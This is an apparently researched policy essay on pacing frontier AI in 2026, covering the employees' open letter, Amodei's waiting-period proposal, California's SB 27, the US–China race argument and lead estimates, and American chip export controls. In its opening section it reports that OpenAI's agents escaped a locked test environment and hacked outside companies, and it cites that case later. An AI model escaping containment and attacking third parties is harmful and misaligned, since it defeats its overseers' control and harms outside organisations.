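On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

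The letter followed several alarming disclosures listed in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, the company reported that its AI was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

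The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for an immediate one. In its endorsement, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI places the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Someone who thinks the United States should never slow down alone could therefore have signed the letter.

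A week later, members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, described how Washington could act by itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think the government could require pacing today with little preparation. They offer four options:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models. To enforce it, the government could make companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
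- Minimum shares of computing power for approved uses, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes. These figures would leave at most 5 percent for everything else.
- A limit on the models that may help with AI research, for example only those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A maximum level of risk, as judged by independent assessors.

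The fourth is their ideal, but they admit it would be hard to do well. Their example is a limit of 1 percent existential risk a month. A company that reached the limit every month would run a risk of about 11 percent over a year (1 − 0.99¹²), so the permitted level would matter as much as the method.

In November, Amodei outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. It would also let the government block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. The most novel part is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. He opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian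 states to build powerful AI first.

Auditors could check compliance with a waiting period fairly simply. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer give an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the exact model. For a set number of days afterward, the developer's staff may use the model only for safety testing. They may continue training it, because a ban on training could encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90.

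Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly short and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

California could act before Congress. On 8 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would cap the share of computing power that very large developers spend on frontier research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. Both limits would start in April 2027 and cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year and had trained at least one very large model. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the bill could meaningfully slow AI development, though they advised one of its co-sponsors.

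### The race argument

The usual objection to such rules has four steps.

1. A safety rule slows American developers.
2. Chinese developers do not have to follow the rule and continue as before.
3. The American lead shrinks and may disappear.
4. Companies and officials then argue that the country cannot afford the rule, and the government drops it.

People who expect the fourth step may oppose the rule from the start. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein disagrees with the argument but describes a second version of it in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026). He writes that many people also expect a rule to achieve nothing, because the harms it prevents in America would come from China instead.

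The first three steps can be written as a formula. Let L be the American lead in months and D the delay that a rule causes at the American frontier. Let s be the share of that delay that passes on to Chinese developers because they learn from American work. The remaining lead is

L − (1 − s)D.

If s is 0, Chinese progress is fully independent and the lead shrinks by the whole delay. If s is 1, both countries slow equally and the lead stays the same.

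The fourth step is a political prediction that depends on how small a lead over China officials and voters would accept. A shrinking lead has not stopped legislation so far. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, the same month the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and set off a debate about whether China had caught up. But the Illinois law does little to slow anyone, so it is weak evidence of how legislators would treat a law that did.

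### How long is the American lead?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index estimates both each model's ability and each test's difficulty, so a good result on a hard test counts for more. On this index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

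scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, used both this index and a simpler one from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to judge Kimi K3. The two indexes gave very different answers. So did two ways of defining the gap. A backward-looking gap measures how long ago American models had the ability that Chinese models have now, while a forward-looking gap measures how long Chinese models will take to reach the current American level.

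| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 with earlier American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01, ECI | Kimi K3 with earlier American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight with closed models | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, on hacking tasks | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese with American models | 7 on average |
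| scaling01, forecast | Time for Chinese developers to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 6.6–12.5 |

The two comparisons of open-weight and closed models are only a rough guide, although the best open-weight models are Chinese. The more recent average comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis. AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models.

The lowest estimate is the least useful for judging safety rules. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. Kimi K3 did much worse on a hacking test by the American and British governments, scoring 32.2 percent while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

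Percentage gaps between test scores are even easier to misread. Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford's AI Index that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 percent apart. In October the Chinese state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record, so the two figures probably come from different measures. Neither figure measures the gap in time. When two models both score close to the maximum on a test, a difference of a few points can represent many months of work.

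The forward-looking gap matters more for a slowdown, because it would determine how long American developers stayed ahead if they stopped improving their models today. That gap is a forecast, and newer evidence suggests that scaling01's central forecast of about eight and a half months was too long. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Moonshot model released in October matched an Anthropic model from June on three sets of hacking exercises, a gap of four months. However, this result covers only one kind of task, and Anthropic had a stronger model than the one AISI used.

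### What a 90-day wait would cost

A 90-day wait would not delay AI progress by exactly 90 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research g times as fast as the old one did. Waiting W days to use it then costs

W(1 − 1/g)

days of progress. If the new model speeds up research by 25 percent, g is 1.25 and a 90-day wait costs 18 days. The cost returns with each new generation of models, so after five generations it would reach 90 days. It would be higher if each model were a bigger improvement on the last.

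Two published forecasts account for these repeated waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both forecasts use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement adds little confidence.

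The table below applies the earlier formula to low, middle and high estimates of the lead. It compares a three-month delay, roughly the length of the wait itself, with a five-month delay, the top of Lifland's range. A negative number means China is ahead.

| Estimate of the lead | Months before the rule | After a 3-month delay | After a 5-month delay | After a 5-month delay, if half passes on to China |
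|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, low end | 1.2 | −1.8 | −3.8 | −1.3 |
| ECI, low end for Kimi K3 | 4.4 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 1.9 |
| ECI, average for 2023–2025 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| scaling01's forecast, high end | 12.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

The delay would put China ahead in every case if the lowest estimate of the American lead is right, though American developers would keep most of their lead under the highest. The estimates in between are more credible, and under them the result depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American work. With a lead of 4.4 months and a delay of five, American developers would stay ahead if just over 12 percent of the delay also held back Chinese developers.

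The delay would build up over several generations of models, whereas the calculation treats it as a single loss. At first the wait would barely affect the lead, because companies could still sell a new model to customers while they waited to use it for research. The government would have time to see whether Chinese developers were catching up, and could change the waiting period. Amodei would let an agency lengthen it substantially.

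Published estimates of the American lead also cover only models that outsiders can test. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest models in mid-2026 because the legal position was uncertain, which would make the real lead longer. Test scores don't measure computing power either, and American companies have far more of it. If two countries had equally good models, the one that could run many times as many copies would have more power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, which would allow a longer wait.

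A month of lead may also become more valuable. If AI begins to speed up its own development, models will improve more in a month than they do now, so a three-month lead will mean a larger gap in ability. The same delay would then set the United States back further than it would today.

No estimate in the table would cover a slowdown of several years. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. On this point, even supporters of a slowdown accept much of the race argument. Lifland would still have the United States pause first, partly to show Beijing that it was serious, and resume slowly if China refused a deal.

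### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

Lifland and colleagues argued in their August proposals that pacing American AI development would also slow China's. Chinese companies learn from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American models improved more slowly, there would be less for Chinese companies to copy and for spies to steal.

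tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, also think the present gap is the wrong figure to use. They want to know what it would be if the United States slowed down, so they divide Chinese capabilities into two groups. Some come from China's own chips, researchers and data. Others come from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. Of the American sources, they focus on distillation, since it may contribute a lot and seems possible to stop.

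Nobody has a good estimate of how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, though it competes with them. scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. Distillation could explain that, but so could the advantage of following someone who has already shown what works. Either way, Chinese progress would depend partly on the American frontier. But Chinese developers may also have trained their models to do well on popular tests, which a slower American frontier would not prevent.

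How much a rule slows China also depends on its details. SB 27 would let a company sell a new model to customers during the waiting period, so a Chinese developer that got access could distil it on the usual schedule, and could even use it for research while the American company that built it was still waiting to do so. A cap on research computing would also slow China more, because it would delay the American models that Chinese developers distil. A waiting period would delay those models only later, once slower research had held up the next one.

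### Which rules need China to act?

Sunstein responds to the race argument by saying that many rules would be worth having whatever China did. AI companies can already be sued for libel or fraud, and nobody suggests suspending those laws until China adopts similar ones. A new agency could go somewhat further, for instance by protecting property and computer security, and Americans would still benefit. Sunstein compares such rules to American air pollution rules, which give Americans cleaner air even if China has no similar rules.

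Climate rules are a closer parallel to pacing, because their benefits cross borders. Sunstein thinks such rules can be worthwhile even for a country acting alone, and may encourage others to join. He adds that an AI rule must not stifle useful innovation or endanger American interests. Under that condition, the race argument could still apply in some cases.

Matt Reardon replied in a comment on the essay that the current debate is mostly about rules strong enough to prevent an existential catastrophe. Those rules would restrict the same work that might let one country gain a permanent lead. Each ton of emissions avoided does a little good, but an AI race could have a threshold beyond which the winner takes everything.

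A simple calculation shows where the two disagree. Suppose American and Chinese developers each have an independent 4 percent chance of causing a global disaster. The combined chance is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.8 percent. If an American rule halves the American risk, the total falls to 5.9 percent even if China does nothing, so regulating one country can help. But if the rule also makes Chinese developers more reckless and raises their risk to 6 percent, the total rises to 7.9 percent, which cancels the gain. The calculation also leaves out a possible loss that Reardon raises, which is that China might win a decisive advantage without any accident.

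The three state laws mostly fit Sunstein's first category. An incident report helps Americans whether or not Chinese companies file one, and it is unlikely to make a Chinese developer take more risks. Amodei's waiting period is a mixed case because it could prevent an accident at an American company, like the escape of OpenAI's agents, but it also slows the research that determines who leads.

### The charge of regulatory capture

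David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, rejects the case for new rules on other grounds. He told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks had suggested someone orchestrated the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which set off the September debate. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks had called Amodei's latest plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, for example by burdening their smaller rivals.

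Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big companies did not need to capture these rules because the companies proposed the rules themselves.

It is reasonable to suspect that Anthropic supports regulation out of self-interest, since it would gain if a law slowed its competitors. But the proposals are poorly designed for protecting large companies from small ones. The RAISE Act exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and SB 27 covers only those that spend more than $1 billion on frontier research. A new company could remain exempt from both for years. Licensing and testing requirements are more likely to favor large companies, which can more easily afford the lawyers and staff needed to comply. Legislators could also lower the thresholds later. But a rule that helps large companies could still prevent accidents.

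Sacks has also asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. They don't need it, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to competitors that do not. Axios described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all might prefer to slow down together. Anthropic's behaviour fits this description, since it has adopted a 14-day wait by itself while asking for a law that would bind everyone to 60 to 90 days. An American law could solve the problem among American companies, which are one another's closest competitors, but the same problem would remain between the United States and China.

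Federal legislation still looks difficult. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. The White House is less hostile to some of them than Sacks's remarks suggest. Amodei notes that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to his proposal for independent evaluators inside companies. Democrats will also control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) discusses a federal minimum that would let states adopt stricter rules. Trump could veto such a law but not California's SB 27, so California may impose a waiting period before the federal government does.

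## How far does American control of chips reach?

An American safety law binds developers in the United States. Washington could use its control of chips to put similar duties on developers elsewhere, because many foreign buyers need an American licence to get the best chips. It could grant licences only to buyers who promise to guard their models against theft, report large training runs or test a model before releasing it.

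A buyer has reason to make such a promise only if it gets the chips in return. A data-centre company in Malaysia might accept American conditions in exchange for a reliable supply. A Chinese developer that Washington refuses to supply on any terms would gain nothing by accepting them. Chip controls could slow that developer down, but they give Washington no way to make it run safety tests.

### Conditions on a licence

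The United States already attaches conditions to some chip sales, even to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, and officials now decide case by case. A seller must keep its Chinese sales to no more than half the volume it sells to American customers, the buyer must screen its own customers, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

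None of these conditions concerns the safety of AI models, but a licence could include one that does. The bureau would have to justify it on grounds of national security or foreign policy, the main purposes for which Congress gave it these powers. It could easily justify a duty to protect model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, but a duty to test a chatbot for bias would be much harder to defend.

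Once the chips have arrived, Washington can't easily take them back, so its main sanction is to refuse the next order. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* cites an estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. A chip that is t years old therefore has about

2^(−t/1.9)

of the performance of a new one, which is 69 percent after one year and 33 percent after three. A company that broke its promises would keep a working data centre but fall steadily behind its competitors. That should deter a cloud provider that plans to keep expanding. It would not deter anyone who needed the chips for a single dangerous project.

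### The foreign direct product rule

American export law covers goods that leave the United States and American-made goods that are already abroad. That would miss many AI chips, because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan and a chip can go from there to a buyer in Asia without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule fills the gap. For advanced chips, it has three tests:

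1. The chip must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant whose major equipment is.
2. Its performance must exceed limits that the Commerce Department has set.
3. It must be going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers.

A chip that meets all three tests falls under American law even if the seller and buyer are both foreign. Nearly every advanced chip meets the first, since chip designers rely on American software and foundries on American tools. Morrison Foerster notes that the third test, in its version for advanced computing chips, now covers every destination in the world, although shipments to many of them do not need a licence.

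Washington needs help from the governments of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to regulate the chip industry, although in theory it could regulate almost all of it alone.

Dutch and Japanese firms make chipmaking tools that China cannot yet replace. In December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to many foreign-made tools, but it exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had adopted similar controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. The exemption gave countries an incentive to cooperate. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) describes how foreign toolmakers used unilateral American controls to win Chinese customers from American firms. It recommends fewer such controls and more incentives for allies. Foreign toolmakers that expect more American rules also have a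 reason to design American parts out of their machines, which would eventually weaken the rule's legal basis.

South Korea matters because it makes high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan because TSMC has to find out who is really behind an order. CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had filled orders from other companies for more than two million pieces of silicon that ended up in Huawei's AI chips. The United States now tells foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gave them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is not on an approved list.

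American officials also generally need a host government's permission to inspect a data centre on its territory. Rhodium Group's *All In*, a study of the October 2023 controls, called it a big bet that industry and partner countries would eventually move from resistance to alignment.

### Controls from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Blocks sales of the best AI chips and many chipmaking tools to China |
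| October 2023 | Covers many more chips, and more countries through which they might reach China |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing |
| May 2025 | Trump administration says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Allows sales of Nvidia's H20 to China again |
| January 2026 | Opens case-by-case licensing for the stronger H200 |
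| November 2026 | Restricts chips for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

The original controls, described in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia could sell China a version with slower connections. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says officials underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. A CSIS report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) quotes the bureau's view that the slower chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 the bureau dropped connection speed from its definition and extended the controls to many more chips.

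Each of these steps restricted China and a limited group of other countries. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied worldwide.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule is the closest Washington has come to a worldwide licensing regime for AI. It divided countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit |
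| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | About 50,000 H100s or their equivalent per country through 2027, and more for approved companies |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo | Officials presume refusal |

The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip when officials drafted the rule. Buying a country's full limit of 50,000 would have cost about $1.25 billion. The limit covered the whole period through 2027, so a country that used it up in 2025 could get no more chips under it until after 2027. Buyers could get up to about 1,700 chips without a licence, and these did not count towards the limit.

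The rule measured its limits in computing power, so they would have become tighter as chips improved. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 13,000 of its GB300s. Allowing for further improvement, it estimated that the limit would equal only about 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. A middle-tier country could have kept all the computing power it was promised while its share of the world's total shrank. CSIS describes the goal as keeping these countries at least a generation behind the frontier.

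A company from a middle-tier country could get more chips if it met American security standards and showed that it was cutting its dependence on Chinese suppliers. Once approved, it could install up to about 100,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. The rule built on a scheme for trusted overseas data centres, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had created three months before.

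Large cloud companies from top-tier countries could apply for a single approval covering most of the world. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in those countries and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company using the full 25 percent allowed outside the top tier therefore had to spread it over at least four countries. CSIS thought Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably put the company over the 7 percent limit.

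Approval came with 19 certification and policy requirements. Operators had to vet staff, keep records of their chips, know their customers and protect model weights. They had to notify the government when someone trained an advanced model, which the rule defined as one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Conditions published by the Bureau of Industry and Security also required 60 days' notice before a company moved chips from one country to another. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also controlled the weights of some of the most advanced closed models.

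Nearly all of these duties were security measures meant to keep chips and models away from China. An operator could have met every one of them while training a model that nobody had tested for dangerous abilities. But the required notice of large training runs is the kind of information a safety regulator would need, and adding a duty to test those models would have meant changing the conditions rather than creating a new legal system.

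The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protests from industry and American partners. Countries in the middle tier objected to their rank as well as the limits. Poland and the Baltic states had supported American security policy for years, but the rule put them in the same group as Yemen. Malaysia had the most to lose, since analysts expected its data-centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027.

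CSIS predicted that middle-tier countries might try to build an AI industry that depended less on the United States, without necessarily turning to China. But the rule would have helped some of these countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, which already needed a licence for any advanced chip, by giving them ways to buy some without one.

The rule might also have been too large for the bureau that had to run it. In a January 2025 post on his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell wrote that the bureau had too few people, poor information systems and little capacity for strategic analysis. He contrasted chip controls with financial sanctions, where payments between banks pass through a few central systems that record who is paying whom. No such record exists for shipments of electronics.

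The United States never found out whether the scheme would have worked. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, and the administration withdrew it two days earlier. The episode is good evidence that a worldwide scheme is hard to impose on friendly countries, but poor evidence about whether foreign companies would have accepted American conditions, because they never had to decide.

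### The rule on rented chips

Controls on selling chips left Chinese companies free to rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that the United States has required a licence since November 2023 for sales to a company headquartered in China, even if the buyer is in another country. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore couldn't buy advanced chips without a licence, but a Malaysian company could buy them and let the subsidiary use them over the internet.

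This was legal because the bureau did not count renting out computing power as an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau decided this in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014. Only the customer's instructions and the results cross a border.

The rule in force since 19 November 2026 mostly regulates the chips rather than that decision. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may lose access to future chips.

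The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equal to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

or about $19 million worth at the price CSIS used. That is tiny beside a frontier cluster. Data centres that work together as one system count as a single site, so an operator cannot escape by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent small clusters from many unconnected operators. These would be adequate for serving customers but poorly suited to training a frontier model, for which thousands of chips must exchange data constantly.

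The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule but brought back restrictions on some of the countries it had covered. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Washington has again put conditions on countries it does not regard as adversaries, though this time on five countries rather than most of the world.

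The rule's legal basis may be less secure than its breadth suggests. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Congress has considered a firmer basis. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, would give the bureau power over foreigners' use of controlled chips through the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The November rule targets data centres in third countries. The bill would also cover some foreign use of chips inside the United States, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

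### How much computing power does China have?

The best-known estimate, from Epoch AI, is now old. It used data from March 2025 and put about 75 percent of the performance of large AI clusters in the United States and 15 percent in China. The data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity in such clusters. Epoch AI also counted clusters by location, so China's share left out the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

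Chinese companies can get chips by making them, importing them under licence, smuggling them or renting them. Estimates exist for three of these sources, though they cover different years and kinds of chip.

**Domestic production.** Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single approved company in a middle-tier country own more than that by 2027. Huawei's chips are also generally weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's output has probably grown since. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026.

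Chinese factories can make small advanced chips more easily than large ones. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest foundry, which was more advanced than the controls were supposed to allow. But AI processors are much bigger than phone processors, and a bigger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without one is

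Y = e^(−AD),

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With half a defect per square centimetre, 61 percent of one-square-centimetre phone chips would be perfect, but only 5 percent of six-square-centimetre AI chips. Manufacturers can rescue many imperfect chips by switching off the damaged parts, so real yields are better than this. Still, a foundry can supply millions of phones while struggling to make AI processors in quantity. China also makes little high-bandwidth memory of its own.

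**Smuggling.** The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody records successful smuggling. If the middle estimate is about right, smuggling in 2024 was similar in scale to Huawei's expected output for 2025.

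**Renting.** In early 2025 analysts expected ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. They expected nearly half of Malaysia's capacity to be suitable for the newest Nvidia chips. If nearly half of ByteDance's share was suitable too, and each H100 needed about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking, the company could run over 200,000 H100s in Malaysia alone. This is a rough calculation from a forecast, but it suggests renting could provide as much computing power as either of the other two sources.

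Chinese developers seem to agree that rented chips matter. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would advance half as fast and fall another six months behind its American competitors every year. The real loss should be smaller, because a longer wait would probably produce a bigger improvement. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the same pressure on the whole Chinese industry, from the November rule and from American companies' efforts to stop the copying of their models.

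The forecast also shows how much the earlier controls failed to prevent. Moonshot built one of the world's best open-weight models in mid-2026, almost four years after the first chip controls, apparently with the help of foreign data centres that those controls did not cover.

### Is computing power a lasting chokepoint?

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, cites widespread smuggling through third countries and Chinese developers' success in getting more out of each chip. It adds that countries also compete over how widely they use AI, which depends less on having the largest models. It concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented".

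Supporters of the controls, including Anthropic, answer that the United States has never enforced them properly. Until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent the chips they could not buy, and the US government allowed sales of the H20 and H200. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the H200 policy gives China high-end chips it would otherwise lack and so helps it build better frontier models. On this view, China's progress under leaky controls is little evidence of what tight ones would achieve. The argument has some force, but it can be used to excuse any failure. Smuggling and political pressure for exemptions are part of how export controls work in practice, so a policy that needs perfect enforcement to succeed is weak.

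Chatham House's point about efficiency needs more care. A more efficient training method lets a Chinese developer reach a given level of ability with fewer chips, so controls cannot keep China below that level for ever. But American developers can use the same method on many more chips. If both sides have equally good methods and spend their computing power in the same way, the side with less of it reaches each level later by

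T = ln R ÷ ln g

years, where R is the ratio between their computing power and g is the yearly growth in effective computing power, counting both more chips and better methods. Epoch AI's shares from 2025 give an R of 5. If effective computing power grows fourfold a year, the delay is about 14 months. If it grows tenfold, the delay is about eight.

This formula implies that efficiency gains do not cancel an advantage in chips, though Chatham House's DeepSeek example might suggest they do. It also implies that the faster the whole field moves, the fewer months of lead that advantage provides. The estimates of the American lead given earlier mostly fall between four and nine months, roughly what a several-fold advantage in computing power would produce in a fast-moving field. Other causes, such as copying American models, could produce the same gap.

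Chatham House also accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. It wants governments to add other controls, including thresholds for training, limits on who can use a model and on what scale, and identity checks for cloud customers. A developer would find it harder to get around all of these than around one. The November rule already moves in this direction, since data-centre operators must find out who their customers are to comply with it.

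How long a chokepoint has to last depends on what Washington wants from it. If the goal is to protect the American lead during the waiting periods of 60 to 90 days discussed earlier, delaying China by a few more months could be enough. If the goal is to use licences to impose safety duties abroad, the controls have to last as long as the duties do, and foreign buyers must have no other supplier. Huawei does not yet make enough chips to supply both China and the rest of the world, but that could change within a few years.

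American chip policy may be less stable than American technology. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States issued a worldwide licensing scheme, abandoned it, loosened restrictions on sales to China twice, and then tightened the rules on renting chips. Chatham House warns that such changes make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. A foreign company would also hesitate to rebuild its data centres around American conditions that the next administration might drop.

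### Bills before Congress

Congress is close to making some of the controls harder to reverse. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, to China for at least 18 months (Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The ban would prevent a president from approving these sales as part of a trade deal, as Trump did with older chips.

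The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips that can show whether someone has diverted them. One option is to have each chip answer a signal from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A quick answer to a server in Singapore would therefore prove that the chip was not in mainland China, but a slow one would not show where the chip was, because the network might be congested.

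Commerce could choose on-site audits instead. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits when only random or short-notice ones would catch an operator who moves chips before inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors use surprise visits for the same reason. The same tracking could also help verify an international agreement.

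As introduced, the MATCH Act would give allied governments a deadline to adopt American limits on selling chipmaking tools to China, and would extend American controls to their toolmakers if they missed it. This would replace the December 2024 exemptions with something closer to an ultimatum. It might quickly close the gap between American and allied controls but hurt the governments whose inspectors and customs officers Washington needs.

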